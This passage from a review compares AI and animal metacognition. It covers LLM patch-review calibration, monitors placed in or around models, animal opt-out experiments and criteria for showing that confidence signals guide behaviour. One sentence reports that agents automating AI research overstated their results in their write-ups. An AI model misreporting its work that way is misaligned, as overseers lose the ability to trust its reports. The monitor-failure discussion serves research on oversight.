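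Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its forecasts more accurate. For another patch that failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and estimated an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25 per cent, having found that a later part of the program would drop the new information.

For GPT, though, searching for bugs mostly lowered the forecasts whether or not the patch was good. They fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, and a simple statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts gave better calibration. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, which suggests that its search found real faults, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. The search cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. By Russell and Wefald's rule, the extra 29 cents would be a waste for GPT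 if the correction could do the same job, but might be worthwhile for Claude.

Success is even harder to judge in open-ended work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

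### Monitors inside and around the model

Some of these systems rely on the model's own forecast, while others put the monitor in the program around it.

| Arrangement | What it does | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | Ranks tasks by its chance of success, after training | Is much worse at judging the current attempt |
| A program reads the model's probabilities | Acts, or asks for help if several options remain | New situations differ from the examples, or retraining changes the probabilities |
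| A separate agent reviews the work | Can find faults that the first agent missed | Plausible work reassures it, and it may share the first agent's mistakes |
| A planner checks conditions and effects | Detects failed actions and makes a new plan | Misses conditions that nobody listed and consistent errors of perception |

Retraining can turn a useful signal into a harmful one. Before Hathidara's training, the spread of the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the AUROC of this spread fell below chance, to 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop, because the word probabilities were now most concentrated on steps that led to failure. A harness that used the spread to decide when to ask for help would then have asked in the wrong cases.

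Using another company's model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, but both were overconfident about their own patches and about other models'. Taking a vote wouldn't have helped much either, because all three models made the same forecast about whether an attempt would succeed in 87 per cent of cases before the work began, and only 13 per cent of those shared forecasts were right.

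A system can still regulate itself through an external monitor when its model has no access to the model's own internal state. In Oloo and colleagues' robot, the vision-language model answers each question separately, and the program around it detects when the answers conflict. The robot then changes its viewpoint and, if necessary, its plan. This counts as coordination, although the information about reliability comes from the whole system rather than the model alone, and the same loop could run with a different model.

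A harness could also supply the kind of self-knowledge that Variengien's models lacked. It could record how often the model succeeds at each kind of task and use the record to choose plans, much like the self-monitoring machine that Dehaene and colleagues describe. The record would last across conversations, but the harness would have to rebuild it whenever someone replaced the model.

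## What would show that metacognition directs behaviour

When a harness makes a robot ask for help, researchers can read the rule in the harness's code, but if the monitoring happens inside a model, they have to infer it from experiments. Psychologists have long had the same problem with animals, which can't say how sure they are.

### Animals that decline difficult tests

The first published test, in 1995, used a bottlenose dolphin. It learned to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard any lower tone. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin pressed the third paddle mostly after tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes.

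The dolphin may have been monitoring its own uncertainty, but Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives three other explanations. The dolphin might have learned that tones in that range seldom earned a reward. It might have learned to press the third paddle in response to its own hesitation, which an onlooker could also have noticed. Or the responses may have competed, so that the dolphin pressed the third paddle whenever neither of the others attracted it strongly.

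Hampton calls these mechanisms public and contrasts them with private ones, which rely on privileged access. You use a private mechanism when you search your memory for the title of B. F. Skinner's first book.

In 2001, Hampton published an experiment designed to exclude the public mechanisms. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, took a test of whether they could recognise it. On some trials they could decline the test before it appeared, and on others they had to take it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less attractive one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they tended to decline when their memory was poor.

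The monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over the answers or to competition between an answer and the option to decline. The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys could not have learned which ones were difficult. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember. Hampton considers one remaining public explanation, that the monkeys could sense whether they were alert, perhaps from their posture. But this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture made the monkeys alert. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that later experiments confirmed the results for longer delays and missing pictures.

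| Experiment | What the animal can do when unsure | Public explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Swap the tone for an easy one | Avoiding certain tones, reacting to hesitation, competing responses |
| Monkeys choosing between tubes, one with food in it | Look down the tubes first | Competing responses: a monkey that saw where the food went may reach for it at once |
| Monkeys betting tokens after they answer | Bet only a few | Reacting to hesitation: slow answers are more often wrong |
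| Hampton's monkeys | Decline before seeing the test | Sensing alertness, if a picture brings it on |

### Carruthers's first-order explanation

Peter Carruthers raised a different objection. He argued that beliefs and desires vary in strength, and that an animal can act on their strength without representing it. Suppose a monkey values its favourite food at 10 and the food it is sure to get by declining the test at 6. If its memory of the picture is strong, it might expect to win the favourite food 90 per cent of the time, so the test is worth 9 and the monkey takes it. If its memory is weak, it might expect to win 40 per cent of the time, so the test is worth 4 and the monkey declines. In both cases the monkey compares two prospects of food without thinking about its memory.

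Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, also attribute such choices to estimates of risk. They think animals search for information out of something like curiosity, in which the animal's questions are about the environment and not about its own ignorance.

Hampton's controls don't exclude this explanation, because the strength of a memory is already private. Carruthers can accept that the monkeys use information nobody else has and still deny that they represent it as being about themselves. He also suggested that some species have a gatekeeper, a mechanism that holds back action when two plans are almost equally strong and starts a search for more information. Defenders of animal metacognition consider this mechanism already metacognitive because it assesses first-order processes. It would also qualify under Nelson and Narens's definitions, since it monitors how close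 the plans are and controls what the animal does next.

### What brain experiments added

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence*, trained rats to judge which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired as models of confidence predicted, and the rats' past rewards for each odour could not readily explain this. The rats were also willing to wait longer for a delayed reward when their confidence was expected to be higher.

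These results supported the idea that animals have a confidence signal but weakened the case for calling it metacognition, because Kepecs and colleagues showed that relatively simple operations could compute it. The brain also does not always use separate neurons to represent confidence. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that could take a smaller, certain reward instead of one that depended on their judgement of moving dots. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes the activity of these neurons as building up with the evidence for a choice. The same neurons also carried information about confidence.

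Recordings can't show whether behaviour depends on a neural signal. To test this, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, as reported in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. The rats judged an odour mixture, went to the left or right port, and waited there for water. The water usually came 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice, but the rats received none after wrong choices or after 10 to 15 per cent of correct ones. On those unrewarded trials, the researchers could measure how long a rat would wait before giving up.

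A rat should leave when waiting any longer is worth less than starting again. Lak and colleagues calculated the best waiting time $T$ as

$$T = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, $\tau$ describes how quickly the chance of a late reward falls off (1.5 seconds in this experiment), and $\kappa$ is the average number of rewards per second. If a rat earns a reward every 15 seconds, $\kappa\tau$ is 0.1, and the rat should wait 6.6 seconds when it is 90 per cent confident and 3.9 seconds when it is 60 per cent confident. The rats' waits fitted the model closely. For the same odour mixture, they chose more accurately on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones, so the waits reflected more than the difficulty of the odour.

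When the researchers used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats, the rats judged odours as accurately as before, and their average wait did not clearly change. But they waited less after correct choices and more after wrong ones, so their waits were a worse guide to whether they had chosen correctly. General impatience would have shortened both kinds of wait. In two other rats, the drug also affected the part of the cortex that processes smells, and their accuracy fell. In three more, it missed the intended region and changed neither their accuracy nor the pattern of their waits.

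The experiment is good evidence that behaviour can depend on a confidence signal that the task itself doesn't need. Lak and colleagues leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere. Carruthers could still say that how long the animal waits depends on how strongly it expects water.

### How first-order and second-order confidence differ

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, looked for cases in which the two accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose a person has to judge whether some dots are moving left or right. Her brain produces a noisy number $x$, which averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1. She chooses "right" if $x$ is above zero. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are moving right is

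$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

In a first-order model, a person's confidence comes from the same number, $x$, as her choice. If $x$ is 0.5, she chooses "right" and is 73 per cent confident. If the probability of "right" were below 50 per cent, she would have chosen "left", so her confidence in her own choice can never fall below 50 per cent. She can feel that she is guessing but can't judge that she has probably made a mistake. In practice, people often notice their mistakes straight away.

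Fleming and Daw describe two models that avoid this problem. In a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the original evidence. In a second-order model, confidence is based on a separate, partly overlapping source of evidence and on the choice itself. The person judges her choice much as she would judge someone else's, by combining what she knows about the dots with how reliable the chooser is. The table gives her confidence after she chooses "right" on the basis of $x = 0.5$. In the second-order case, the errors in the two sources are independent, and she normally chooses correctly 84 per cent of the time.

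| Model | What her confidence depends on | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The original evidence, 0.5 | 73% |
| Postdecisional | The original 0.5 plus new evidence of −1.5 | 12% |
| Second-order | Separate evidence of −1.5 plus the fact that she chose "right" | 21% |

Noticing an error counts against the simplest first-order model but doesn't establish second-order monitoring. A language model that writes a wrong answer and then corrects it may just have worked on the question again. Researchers could test this by showing it the same answer and saying that another model wrote it. If it finds the mistake just as easily, its original correction isn't evidence that it was monitoring how it produced the answer.

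Only the second-order model predicts that a person's own action will affect her confidence. If her separate evidence is exactly zero, she has no reason to favour either direction before she chooses. Once she has chosen "right", she can be 84 per cent confident, because her choices are usually correct. Fleming and Daw's simulation, in which the evidence behind her choice overlaps with the evidence behind her confidence, gives about 70 per cent. People's ratings should therefore distinguish correct answers from errors better if they choose before rating their confidence. Siedlecka and colleagues found this when people judged whether a word solved an anagram. More time to think could have the same effect, so a strict test would have to keep the time equal.

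All three models predict some familiar signs of confidence, so these signs can't distinguish between them. Lak and colleagues' rats waited longer on easy mixtures than on difficult ones after a correct choice, but less long after an error. The first-order model predicts the shorter waits because an error on an easy mixture usually happens when noise pushes the evidence just past the boundary, which leaves the rat with low confidence. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* gives a human example. People's ratings of how much they had caused an event depended on sensory noise, as a metacognitive judgement should, but the researchers could explain the ratings without assuming that people assessed their own noise.

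In Fleming and Daw's model, a monitor detects fewer errors the more closely its evidence matches the evidence behind the choice, and none if the two are identical. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that, on unfamiliar topics, models' confidence followed the consistency of their answers, so the models failed to detect mistakes they made consistently.

### The evidence required

Suppose a robot clears glasses from the tables of a dimly lit restaurant. Researchers find a quantity in its activations that is usually low when the robot misjudges what it sees, and they suspect that this quantity signals how reliable the robot's vision is. To show that the signal coordinates the robot's behaviour, they would need five kinds of evidence, each building on the last.

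#### The signal tracks the robot's own state

The robot makes more mistakes in the dark, so a signal that only measured brightness would also be low when the robot was wrong. To rule this out, researchers can keep the image the same and disturb the robot's visual processing. The signal should fall even though the room is no darker. They should also train a separate program to predict the robot's mistakes from the images alone, then check that adding the signal improves the predictions. Lak and colleagues met a similar standard by comparing how long rats waited after smelling the same odour mixture, while Ackerman controlled statistically for visible signs of difficulty.

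The signal might measure a side effect of the disturbance, such as larger activations, instead of the reliability of the robot's vision. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the two. The researchers could enlarge the activations without harming the robot's vision, then harm its vision without enlarging them. If the signal measures reliability, it should respond only when vision is harmed.

#### Changing the signal changes choices but not skill

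For each of 1,000 glasses, the robot now either says whether the glass is empty or full, or asks a person. It asks about 20 per cent of them. In separate trials where it has to answer, it gets 70 per cent right. When the researchers lower the signal, the robot asks about 50 per cent of the glasses.

If the robot still gets 70 per cent right when it has to answer, this suggests that the signal helps control when the robot asks for help. If its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, which is chance, the intervention may have damaged its ability to tell full glasses from empty ones, and a robot that can't do the task has good reason to ask more often. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes a similar problem in monkeys. When researchers suppressed a visual area while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, both the monkeys' choices and their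 confidence shifted, as one would expect if the evidence had changed.

We can't tell from an accuracy of 70 per cent how the intervention increased the robot's requests. If the robot answered all 1,000 questions, it would get 300 wrong. Suppose its original 200 requests covered 120 of those mistakes. It then answered 620 of the other 800 questions correctly, or 77.5 per cent. If the intervention makes it ask more often at random, its accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer should stay at about 77.5 per cent. If the intervention makes it also ask about the remaining glasses it was least sure of, its 500 requests might cover 230 mistakes. It would then answer 430 of the other 500 questions correctly, or 86 per cent.

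| | Asks for help | Right when it has to answer | Right when it chooses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 20% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Extra requests depend on confidence | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Extra requests are random | 50% | 70% | 77.5% |
| The robot can no longer do the task | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even 86 per cent would not prove that the researchers had lowered the robot's confidence, because they might have made it more cautious instead. Taking 20 points off every confidence rating has the same effect on the robot's choices as requiring 20 points more before it answers. Lak and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment in which silencing the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, made monkeys opt out more often without making them worse at the task. The monkeys might have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive.

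To tell lower confidence from general caution, the researchers could show the robot two glasses and lower the signal for only one, much as Shea and Frith proposed lowering a person's confidence in one of two stimuli. The robot should ask mainly about that glass if the change lowers its confidence, but more about both if the change makes it more cautious. Raising the signal should reduce requests, and an equally large change to the activations in a random direction should have little effect.

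The researchers also need enough trials to say that accuracy stayed the same. With 200 glasses, the margin of error on 70 per cent is about 6 percentage points, so they could easily miss a real drop to 66 per cent. With 2,000 glasses, the margin is about 2 points.

#### The same signal affects perception, planning and action

If a robot handling glasses in the dark asks for help at the right time, it has regulated one decision. If a shared confidence signal coordinates its behaviour, low confidence should also make it look again, plan a route that leaves more room around the glasses, and feel for each glass before gripping it. But separate parts of the system could produce the same behaviour by each responding to the darkness. Researchers can rule this out by changing the signal while keeping the images the same, and checking whether all these behaviours change.

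They would also have to rule out general caution, which could slow the robot's movements and widen its route. As a control, they would lower the corresponding signal for *touch*. The robot should then rely more on its camera and less on its fingers, the opposite of what it should do when its vision is unreliable. General caution would have much the same effect in both cases.

The formula for combining sight and touch predicts the size of the change. In the earlier example, weighting the two senses equally raised the estimated width from 10.6 to 11.5 cm. If the intervention makes the robot treat its vision as no more reliable than its touch, its estimate of a glass's width should shift in the same way, and it should open its gripper wider to match. A general slowing would not produce that shift.

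#### Removing the signal harms coordination but not the separate skills

Suppose the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of three steps: finding the right glass, planning a clear route, and gripping without spilling. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, it would complete 73 per cent of jobs. With the signal intact, it completes 85 per cent, because it looks again or changes its plan when its vision is poor.

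Deleting the signal could disturb the rest of the network. A gentler method is to replace its value with one from another, randomly chosen job. The signal then keeps its usual range and average but no longer matches the robot's current state. If success then falls to 73 per cent while each skill stays at 90 per cent, the robot has lost the benefit of coordination. If each skill falls to 80 per cent, success will fall to 51 per cent, and damage to the skills could explain the whole loss.

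The researchers also need a task that is equally hard but doesn't require the robot to adjust one skill to another, such as recognising glasses in a very cluttered scene. Without it, they may only show that interference harms difficult tasks more than easy ones. The same concern applies to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which found that removing J-space content harmed two-step reasoning but spared many simpler tasks. Its experiments come closest to this kind of evidence, although the content they removed was mostly about the task.

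#### The effect holds in tasks nobody trained

A robot trained in dark restaurants may have learned separate rules for looking again, planning and gripping in the dark. The best control is a new task in which the old cue has the opposite meaning. In a greenhouse with strong glare, for example, the robot sees worst where it is brightest. A signal of visual reliability should still fall when the robot sees badly and have the same effects, while a rule about darkness would make the robot careful in the wrong places. Researchers should decide how to measure and change the signal before they test it on the new task. If they adjust their method for each task, they may be finding a different signal every time.

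Hampton proposed such a test for the dolphin, in which it would have to distinguish a tone of 3,100 hertz from tones between 2,200 and 3,099 hertz. If it had only learned to avoid tones near 2,100 hertz, it would have to learn again which tones to decline. Brown's *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* reports that monkeys that had learned to use the option to decline in one kind of task also used it in another, which is provisional evidence that they relied on a general cue such as uncertainty.

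Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a language model to report its states may create a mechanism that works only for the trained task. Tests of fine-tuned models can still provide good evidence, but only if both the cues and the responses differ from those used in training.

### How the published experiments compare

The table applies these requirements to the main experiments. "Partly" means the effect was weak or inconsistent, or an important control was missing. "By design" means engineers wrote the rule connecting the signal to the behaviour. "Task content" means the researchers changed representations of things such as spiders and countries, rather than of the model's own reliability.

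| Experiment | Tracks the system's own state | Changes choices but not skill | Affects perception, planning and action | Removal harms only coordination | Holds in untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton: monkeys declining memory tests | Probably | No test | No test | No test | Partly |
| Lak and colleagues: silencing rats' orbitofrontal cortex | Yes | Yes | No test | No test | No test |
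| Binder and colleagues: self-prediction | Partly | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Ackerman: delegation and second-chance games | Partly | No test | No test | No test | Partly |
| Kumaran and colleagues: changing Gemma's tendency to abstain | Partly | Partly | No test | No test | No test |
| Lindsey: concept injection and disowned words | Yes, for injected concepts | Partly | No test | No test | Partly |
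| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*: J-space swaps and removals | Unclear | Task content | No test | Task content | Task content |
| Ren and colleagues: robots that ask for help | Partly | By design | No test | No test | No test |
| Oloo and colleagues: a robot that looks again and replans | Partly | No test | Partly, by design | Partly | No test |
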